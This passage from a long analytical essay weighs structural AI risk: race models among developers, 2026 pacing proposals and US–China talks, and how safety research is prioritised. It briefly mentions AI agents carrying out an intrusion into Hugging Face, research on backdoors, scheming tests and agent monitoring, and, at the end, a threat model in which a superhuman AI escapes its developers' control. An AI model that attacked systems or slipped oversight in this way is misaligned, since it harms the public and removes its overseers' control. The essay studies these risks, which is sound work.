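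Even so, they give conflict no research problem of its own. Their two research directions treat rivalry as a condition that leaders must cope with, and neither aims to reduce it. They come closest when they remark that using machine learning to help people cooperate "may emerge as a research area". They call their list incomplete, but this is a large omission, given that the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competition as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which the agenda cites, had already listed unsafe development races among the social conditions that make catastrophe more likely. Critch and Krueger pointed out that two teams may both understand how hard alignment is and still take resources away from safety to beat each other.

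### Structural risk

Discussions of AI risk usually separate accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, from misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division covers only the last step before the harm. They add structural risk, which comes from the incentives and pressures on everyone involved. The categories of accident and misuse focus attention on one person, such as a careless engineer or a criminal, whose better behaviour would have prevented the harm. A structural risk would stay roughly the same if one person behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

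One example used in the argument is the railways of 1914, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. According to a well-known but disputed interpretation, their interlocking timetables still forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war.

AI could also change the structure of a conflict without taking part in it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at finding hidden submarines and missiles, a state might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself.

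Structure also affects how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe had detected her, without identifying her, early enough for an emergency stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The case also counts as an accident, since a more cautious engineer might have left the brake on. Most real cases probably mix carelessness and incentives, so it is more useful to ask how structure contributed to each incident than to treat structural risk as a separate class of incidents.

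### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of competition as a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

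A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

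Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a lead *L*.

1. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than *L* below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can win with a safety level just under *s* − *L*, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − *L*.
2. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
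3. Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* − *L* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*.
4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses *s* = *L*/*e*, or 1 if *L*/*e* is greater than 1.

The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it accepts defeat | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
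|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row the follower's two options are worth the same, so it has no reason to cut its safety further. The teams' capabilities and the technology are the same in every row, so the chance of disaster falls from 80 per cent to zero only because the teams mind each other's success less.

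A lead of 0.2 is one possibility, and the paper also gives formulas for the average over all possible leads. The next table shows the results for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
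|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

The last column does not reach zero because the two teams are often less than 0.2 apart, and a leader with a follower close behind has to cut its safety. The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. This surprised the authors, who call it an information hazard, meaning that true information can make people less safe.

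Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

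### Objections to the race model

The game assumes a single race with one winner, a disaster that is equally bad for everybody, and an exact trade-off between safety and speed. It has no customers, regulators or second attempts, and every team dislikes every other team equally. The paper presents it as a simplified model, so its exact percentages should not be taken as estimates of real risk. The direction of the results is more trustworthy, but it also depends on these assumptions.

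Later models changed two of them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams develop AI over many rounds. A team that ignores precautions moves faster and saves money, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has gained, so it bears part of the risk itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that outsiders discover a team has ignored safety, after which nobody adopts its product.

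A hypothetical example shows how the risk of discovery can remove the incentive to skip precautions. Suppose that skipping them doubles a team's speed, and that teams share the market in proportion to speed. Against a careful rival, a careless team takes two thirds of the market instead of half. If outsiders expose it a quarter of the time, and it loses its whole share when exposed, its expected share falls to one half, the same as if it had been careful. This leaves out the money the team saves on precautions and any prize for finishing first, both of which would raise the rate of exposure needed to remove the incentive.

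A deeper disagreement is whether racing is rational. Supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that people overestimate the gains from winning, that racing increases several kinds of risk, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, each government mainly needs to understand its own interests, but if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, governments will also need an agreement with penalties.

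The 2013 game supports a middle position. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) derives each team's expected payoff from it. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and full knowledge would each get 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both were completely safe. Both teams therefore have good reason to want an agreement, but a follower that lags by less than the full range of capability would still be tempted to break it. Lower enmity reduces that temptation. A windfall clause is a promise by developers to share extremely large profits, which is one way to make a rival's victory less unwelcome.

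Some experimental evidence also comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but raised the participant's risk of losing their winnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers conclude that unsafe behaviour came from early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not from a taste for risk alone. They recommend reducing competitive pressure, although this goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which varied the maximum risk but not the level of competition. Participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer risks other people's lives.

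### Competitive pressure in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the leader's choice in the race model, where a team takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The rule is defensible for one company, because pausing while level with its rivals may only change who comes first. But if all the leading companies adopted it, none would pause in a close race, which is when safety is lowest in the model.

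By September, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives makes the risks of AI worse. His reasons for slowing down were the growing part that AI systems play in building their successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* sets out his three steps:

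- Companies should give outside evaluators lasting access to their offices and systems, similar to an employee's, and let them publish what they find.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to growth in capability. Governments may need to exempt them from parts of competition law, since rivals that agree to hold back their products could otherwise break it.
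- Governments should seek agreements with other countries, particularly China, that allow for the danger of secret violations.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. This counts against the idea that they regard each other's success as a disaster, but the endorsement required little of them, and a company that expected the others to keep racing could have endorsed a slower pace too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes putting the slower pace into practice as the harder part, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

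Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law he proposes for the most advanced developers. It would require risk assessments before internal use as well as before release, compulsory outside testing, and embedded evaluators at every such company. Regulators could block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. For the first 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except in safety work. Amodei now says that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, and the structural view leads to the same conclusion.

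Anthropic also took steps on its own, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work. According to Diario TI, Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. A company in the race model with high enmity would not have done this. The models that include exposure explain it better, since customers and governments had been reading about the summer's intrusions for months and a reputation for care had become more valuable.

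In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. He compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver ought to stop. He had read the September essay as an offer to slow to about 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85.

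AISI's estimate that the horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months allows a rough check of this. At that rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 7 per cent in 14 days, or about a tenth of a doubling. A wait of 60 to 90 days would equal roughly two fifths to three fifths of a doubling. These figures overstate the effect of a wait, because a developer can keep using its older models for research in the meantime. Häggström's criticism of the 14 days therefore seems fair, though a first experiment may be useful as a precedent that a law could extend.

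Another critical post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses Anthropic's older strategy of a "race to the top". The company tries to show that responsible development can succeed commercially, so that others copy its practices to win customers and recruits. Amodei reports that this often works when job candidates tell other companies why they turned them down. But Anthropic stays close to the front of the race to have this influence, which encourages others to speed up. The post argues that it could set the same example from second place. Nobody has measured how the effect of Anthropic's example compares with its effect on other companies' speed.

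### The US government and China

Amodei's proposals would require government action, most of which the US president opposes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Donald Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle the technology. He calls AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that people have to watch. Some members of Congress want far more government action than Amodei does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development.

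Trump's government has nonetheless opened talks with China, its main rival, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments' statements agree on a dialogue about risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. The statements name the subject differently because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI", while Beijing kept "AI".

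Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent said before the November meeting in Shenzhen that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the United States and China. VOA reports that he later said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this.

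The understanding addresses the danger of weaponised AI described in the 2021 agenda. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A country that prefers human control can therefore still abandon it for fear of its rival. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears that without clear limits, commanders will come to rely on AI recommendations under the pressure of war.

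Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that norms between rivals require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where the limits lie, technical means to monitor them, and political means to punish violations. By December 2026 the United States and China had a forum where they could work on a shared definition, and one unwritten limit as a step towards agreement on the rest. VOA and Mint report nothing on monitoring or punishment. Even if the other conditions are not met, the incident channel could still help in a crisis, as the Cold War hotline was meant to.

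The race model also shows a tension in American policy, which restricts China's access to advanced chips while seeking cooperation. Amodei supports both. Chip controls may increase both the American lead and enmity, and in the model a longer lead makes the leader safer while greater enmity makes it less safe. In an invented example, if the controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If enmity rises only to 0.6, safety increases to 0.5. The value of the controls therefore depends on how China reacts, which the model does not predict.

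### What machine-learning researchers can do

Machine-learning researchers can do little about the enmity between two governments, but they can reduce how much developers give up for safety. In the 2013 game, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by *k* units instead, the same four steps give the leader a safety level of *L*/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, as halving enmity does. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect early safety research to lower costs and so reduce the pressure to take shortcuts. They add that regulators can set higher and less intrusive standards when the methods for meeting them already exist.

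Making safety easier to achieve helps only if companies use the safeguards, and OpenAI had switched off some of its existing safeguards before the attack on Hugging Face. The model also implies that research can reduce safety if it improves capabilities. In the model, a published result that halves the lead by helping the follower catch up also halves the leader's safety.

Safety research could also help rivals verify that each of them is keeping a promise. Auditing tools are one of the few extensions that Hendrycks and colleagues name for systemic safety. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows the need for them, because nobody outside the company can see whether its staff have used a new model for capability research. If researchers built records of which model did which job, and the company could not alter them, an embedded evaluator could examine them. Somebody would then have to separate capability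 research from the safety work that the proposed law would allow, but many projects serve both purposes.

China and the United States would struggle to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, because each would probably refuse to admit the other's evaluators to its laboratories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as an agreement between tense rivals. The two sides could verify that treaty largely by satellite. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its computers are doing. Researchers would need ways to check whether a training run exceeded an agreed limit without exposing the model.

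Secrecy makes work on verification tools more urgent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can increase danger, but they accept that secrecy can damage trust. A good verification tool would therefore reveal a developer's precautions and as little as possible about its models' capabilities.

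Such a tool would not have to catch every violation. In the example of the careless team, exposing carelessness a quarter of the time was enough to remove the gain from it. But that result depends on customers leaving a team once they learn it is careless, which they can do only if they find out before the damage is done. A government that breaks an agreement has no customers to lose, so its rivals would have to be willing to penalize it themselves.

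## What the argument implies for research priorities

Researchers who work on security tools, decision aids or ways to verify promises can't spend that time on the model. Even if a model's surroundings contribute to risk, the next researcher may be more useful elsewhere, because a large source of risk may already have thousands of people working on it, or nobody may know how to reduce it. Since cutting any factor in the risk formula by the same proportion lowers the risk equally, the choice depends on how much effort progress on each factor takes and on what others already do.

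People who compare charitable causes often write the value of one more worker as three ratios:

Risk removed per extra researcher = (risk removed ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage growth in researchers) × (percentage growth ÷ one extra researcher)

The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness is high in a small field because one newcomer increases the field's size by a large percentage.

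Suppose, with invented figures, that solving a problem with AI models would remove 10 points of risk, and solving one with their surroundings would remove 4. In both fields, 1 per cent more researchers would solve another 0.1 per cent of the problem. If 1,000 people work on models and 100 on surroundings, an extra researcher would remove 0.001 points of risk by working on models and 0.004 by working on surroundings. Working on surroundings is the better choice, but only because few people do it. The advantage would disappear once that field had 400 researchers.

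### The ratings of 2021

At the end of their appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rate each of their research problems from one to three dots on each of these three factors. The dots have the following meanings.

| Score | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress lowers the risk of catastrophes | One of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | A large effort would probably not pay off yet, because of conceptual obstacles or because the work needs far more advanced models |
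| 2 | Progress directly lowers the risk of potential permanent catastrophes | Leading machine-learning conferences give it some attention, or neighbouring problems get plenty | Researchers can expect steady progress |
| 3 | Progress directly lowers the risk of more plausible permanent catastrophes | Leading machine-learning conferences consistently publish few papers on it | A large effort would be highly fruitful, with obvious easy gains |

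The next table lists the scores of the two systemic problems and the five problems with the highest importance, from the latest version of the paper (June 2022). The scores of the two systemic problems were the same in the December 2021 version.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Informed decision-making | 2 | 2 | 2 |
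| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Representative outputs (honest answers with accurate confidence) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden functionality (backdoors and unexpected abilities) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Value learning (teaching models values that are hard to define) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Proxy gaming (exploiting flaws in the measure that stands in for a goal) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The paper lists twelve problems, and all five with an importance of 3 concern models. Cybersecurity is the only problem that scores 3 for both neglectedness and tractability, so the case for it in 2021 rested on those factors, not on greater importance. Each of the five problems about models scores at least as high as informed decision-making on every factor, so the ratings give a researcher who is equally good at all of them no reason to choose decision-making.

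Two other tables in the appendix are more favorable to systemic safety. They show that cybersecurity research directly reduces all four kinds of risk the paper distinguishes, from the failure of a single system to future risks. Research on only one other problem, avoiding unintended consequences, does the same. Research on decision-making helps with four of the paper's five types of hazard, including events so unusual that nobody has planned for them, while research on value learning helps with one.

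Value learning still scores higher for importance, because that score depends on how directly progress averts a permanent catastrophe, not on how many hazards it affects. This puts systemic research at a disadvantage because much of it has the indirect effects that Hendrycks and Mazeika later defended. Counting these effects would probably raise the scores of the two systemic problems, but it would also make the scale easier to abuse.

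### Choosing between two problems

A researcher who could work equally well on cybersecurity (2, 3, 3) or hidden functionality (3, 2, 2) must first decide how much each extra dot is worth, because the dots are ranks. If every extra dot doubles the value, the scores 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 2 and 4. Cybersecurity then scores 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, twice as much as hidden functionality at 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.

If an extra dot of importance multiplies the value by ten and the other dots still double it, cybersecurity scores 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 and hidden functionality scores 100 × 2 × 2 = 400. The two are equal when a dot of importance is worth a factor of four. The choice thus depends on whether preventing a "more plausible" permanent catastrophe matters more than four times as much as preventing a merely "potential" one, which the ratings don't measure. Personal skill can also reverse the result, since under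 the doubling rule someone three times as productive on hidden functionality should work on that.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the table a rough sketch. They point out that a popular problem can have neglected parts. Adversarial robustness, the defence of models against inputs designed to fool them, is a crowded field, but few people study attacks the defender hasn't foreseen. A newcomer may do more good on a popular problem with ready-made projects than on a neglected one where nobody is making progress. They also warn that if the whole community followed the ratings, the neglected problems would soon be overcrowded.

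### The ratings of 2022

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote, rates a similar list of problems by how much each matters for existential risk. It adds a third systemic problem, cooperative AI, which involves making AI systems better at cooperating with people and with each other.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
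| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | Keeps powerful systems from reckless people, who might still build their own; needs no new fundamental research |
| Improving leaders' judgement | 2 | 3 | 2 | Useful, but solves no fundamental safety problem; few researchers care about forecasting |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | The systemic problem aimed most closely at existential risk; research on many interacting agents is especially hard |
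| Honest AI, power-averse AI and moral decision-making (each) | 3 | 3 | 2 | Would reduce many hazards of the model itself; very few people work on them |

Under the doubling rule, cyberdefence again scores 32, but so does each of the three alignment problems in the bottom row. Nine of the twelve problems in the post score 3 for importance, and two of the other three are systemic. The post therefore supports work on the surroundings as one good option among several. Its authors decline to name a single most important problem because they want the field to diversify.

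Five problems appear in both lists under much the same name. Only cybersecurity has identical ratings, and the other four each differ by one dot in one score. For example, anomaly detection dropped from 3 to 2 for tractability, and decision-making rose from 2 to 3 for neglectedness. Part of the difference comes from the post's focus on existential risk, but neglectedness shouldn't depend on that focus. One dot also halves or doubles a result under the doubling rule, so a lead of that size means little.

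Some scores fit the definitions badly. The post gives forecasting a tractability of 2, but its description of forecasting as "fairly outside the capabilities of current models" sounds like a 1 on the 2021 scale. A commenter questioned the neglectedness of cooperative AI because Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent learning in 2020. Whether that field counts depends on how much of it is relevant to safety.

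Hendrycks also asks whether progress on each problem would make AI more capable in general. The post limits cyberdefence to clearly defensive work, such as detectors, and excludes automated penetration testers, which look for ways into a system by attacking it. It lists the objection that funders would have to discourage work that improves attacks. Defensive work is hard to separate from offensive work, because the 2021 paper recommends models that find software flaws, and an attacker can use those too. The distinction has also become less important. AISI thinks that cyber skill increasingly emerges from general progress in programming, so a defensive researcher who avoids building attack tools won't keep that skill out of the next model.

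### How safety research is distributed

The ratings of neglectedness are estimates of how much others publish, and later studies have counted the papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025. The table shows some topics' shares of the 2,182 safety papers from the whole period.

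| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (testing models by attacking them) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Policy and governance | 21 | 1.0% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| Auditing and outside evaluation | 13 | 0.6% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | 0.3% |

The first three topics, all about models, make up 72 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of the safety papers draw on evidence from deployed systems, while 94 per cent use automated metrics. This strongly suggests that safety research still neglects the surroundings of models, but the count is incomplete in the areas that matter most to the argument.

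Silva's list of topics has no category for cyberdefence or resilience, so it cannot show how many papers covered either. A paper about forecasting elections with a language model would probably fall under general machine learning. Silva also defines safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and their catastrophic risks. An earlier count by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used the much broader idea of safety in the 2021 agenda. Under Silva's method, only 27 per cent of the papers they classed as safety count as safety, and most of the others fall under reliability or general machine learning.

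Some research on institutions is classified as AI ethics rather than AI safety. Silva separately counted 4,226 papers on AI ethics, of which 183 concern governance and law and 178 concern auditing. Adding the safety papers on the same subjects gives 395 papers, or about 6 per cent of safety and ethics research combined. That share is still small, but far larger than the 1.6 per cent of safety papers on policy, governance and auditing.

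Companies have similar preferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by large AI companies and leading universities. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers (about 20 per cent) and 438 of the universities' 3,140 (about 14 per cent). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and gave consistently low priority to governance and risks after a system's release. Research on the safety of agents was notably absent, and agents later carried out the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) ranked frequent words in the titles and abstracts it reviewed and found other common topics, including learning to act safely by trial and error, attacks on models, and adapting models to new conditions. These are also mostly problems of the model, though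 word frequency is a crude measure of research effort.

The 2021 score for cybersecurity measures neglect by papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and none of these counts can correct for the work that security researchers publish at their own conferences. The agenda's bibliography includes a 2010 paper from a security symposium on using machine learning to detect intruders, and a 2021 review of the literature on the subject. Plenty of people were therefore already working on cyberdefence, even if machine-learning researchers may have neglected it. A newcomer from machine learning could still bring new skills, but probably not the large advantage that the score of 3 implies.

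### What experts would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate technical research areas in reliability and security, and 53 took part. The list had 105 areas, and each respondent rated areas in the fields they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the problem and using the solution would significantly reduce the risk of harm above 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars. Tractability meant that an extra 10 million dollars over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to score its promise.

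| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
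| Tests of cyber capability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

All five areas concern what models can do or how to monitor them. Research on interactions between many agents also ranked highly, which suggests that it had become more tractable since Hendrycks gave cooperative AI a tractability score of 1.

Eight areas were rated highly important but not tractable with 10 million dollars. All of them involve either understanding models deeply or security engineering, such as controlling access, protecting the keys to a model's weights and securing the supply chain. These security measures address the takeover and theft of AI systems, two of the dangers in the 2021 agenda. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated security programmes over two to five years.

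This casts some doubt on the tractability score of 3. If security scores 2 instead, cybersecurity only ties with hidden functionality in the earlier example, since 2 × 4 × 2 is also 16. If it scores 1, hidden functionality ranks higher. But the survey's security areas differ from what the agenda proposes. Protecting a company's weights takes engineers, hardware and the company's cooperation, whereas a university group can train a better detector of malicious programs by itself. The survey is therefore better evidence for a large funder than for an individual researcher, who might find the agenda's kind of project manageable.

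The survey has other limits. Most of the scores at the top of the ranking came from three or four people, so one different answer could change the order. The researchers mainly invited people who had published on the listed topics, so many were rating their own fields. This makes it unsurprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. The score for promise also leaves out neglectedness, which was part of the 2021 case for cybersecurity.

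The survey leaves out governance and the social side of AI to keep to one kind of remedy. It can be used to rank technical projects against each other, but not to judge whether those projects do more good than changes to institutions.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 affects the two systemic ratings differently. AISI's measurements and the summer's intrusions make serious attacks by AI much more credible than they were in 2021. They do not show that such attacks would do permanent damage, so a 2 for the importance of cybersecurity is still defensible. Its 3 for tractability now looks too high for the parts that need large-scale engineering. Improving decision-making has become more tractable because language models have come close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody has yet shown that the models help leaders in a crisis.

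### Resilience in later agendas

International documents have since covered the surroundings of AI models more explicitly. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which an international group of researchers wrote after a conference in April 2025, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. It includes research on society's resilience in the third area. As O'Brien and colleagues observe, the Consensus does not rank research directions, so it supports including resilience research but not prioritizing it over other directions.

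The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapter on managing risk includes a section on building societal resilience, because safeguards will sometimes fail and society also needs to be able to absorb the shock and recover. The measures it discusses include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats.

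This goes further than the 2021 agenda, whose cybersecurity proposals cover detecting intruders, predicting the next phase of an attack and repairing insecure code, but not restoring a hospital or a power grid afterwards. Recovery (the "ability to cope" term in the extended risk formula) is a promising addition for harms that people can survive and repair. It is less useful against permanent catastrophes, which the 2021 importance scores of 2 and 3 depend on.

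Both documents aim to cover a whole field and have many contributors agree on the content, so a heading in them shows that experts consider a subject relevant, not how much funding it should receive. Silva's counts show that researchers published little on governance and forecasting through 2025, but research agendas take time to lead to papers.

### Technical tools for political problems

Critics use the term techno-solutionism for offering technical tools to solve problems of politics or incentives. The 2021 agenda is open to this criticism because both of its systemic research directions are machine-learning tools, while the dangers it describes include lobbying and commercial pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate the criticism, saying that governance is also needed and that most of their readers do technical work.

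That reply is fair, but it does not change the ratings. The paper defines its subject as machine-learning research, so its table has no row for governance. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues also leaves out governance, so neither ranking can show that tools are the best remedy for hazards in the surroundings. The panel of Saeri and colleagues expected ordinary policy to more than halve the chance of catastrophe from competition, which is slight evidence for governance.

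The charge is weakest where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour. Old software contains flaws because finding them takes expert time, and a model that finds them with little expert time addresses that shortage directly. But people still have to check and install the repairs. If, to use invented figures, a tool finds 500 flaws a month in free software and the volunteer maintainers can check and install only 50 repairs, the list of known but open flaws grows by 450 a month, and anyone who stole it could exploit them. Paying more maintainers would then do more good than improving the tool.

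Auditing tools depend on politics in another way. A tool that reads a developer's training records is useful to a regulator only if the regulator has the legal right to see them. The regulator also needs the tool, because even with full access it would find very little in billions of records it couldn't search. The charge is strongest where people already have the information and the wrong incentives, as some of OpenAI's employees alleged in the case of the German wiki.

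The appendix goes somewhat beyond technical tools. After the ratings, Hendrycks and colleagues outline a four-part strategy for the whole field: training people who can put safety measures in place, doing research, setting standards and giving people reasons to follow them, and building alliances between universities, industry and government. Only one of the four is research. The charge therefore applies more to the ratings, which readers can act on immediately, than to the strategy, which gets about one sentence per part.

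Silva's more basic criticism is that deciding which harms count as catastrophes is itself political. None of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its abstract, although researchers have documented serious harm to them, such as a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. On the 2021 importance scale, a harm short of catastrophe gets no dots. Hendrycks and colleagues say they strongly support research on fairness, privacy and policy, but leave it outside their scope.

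Dividing the work between fields would answer this criticism if the other fields kept their resources and influence. In Silva's figures, ethics research held steady at 5 to 7 per cent of papers while safety research grew, so safety did not displace it at these conferences. Company policies support the criticism more strongly. Most of developers' published safety frameworks require action when a model reaches dangerous capabilities but set no threshold for discrimination, though Silva names NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. A company that uses such a framework to decide which tests to pay for also determines much of its research budget when it chooses what counts as a catastrophe.

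## The objection that a dangerous enough model defeats any surroundings

The research ratings of 2021 and 2022 rest on the assumption that work on a model's surroundings reduces risk. According to one objection, this assumption is false for the most dangerous models. Such a model would plan, hack and persuade far better than the people and software defending against it, and would pursue goals its developers never intended. Defenders can repair only the weaknesses they know about, and the model would find others. If it could reach whatever it wanted and break whatever it reached, exposure and vulnerability in the risk formula would already be at their maximum, and only a smaller hazard could lower the risk.

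Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, defend this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book's description compares a conflict with such a system to playing chess against a modern program, which the best human players don't come close to beating.

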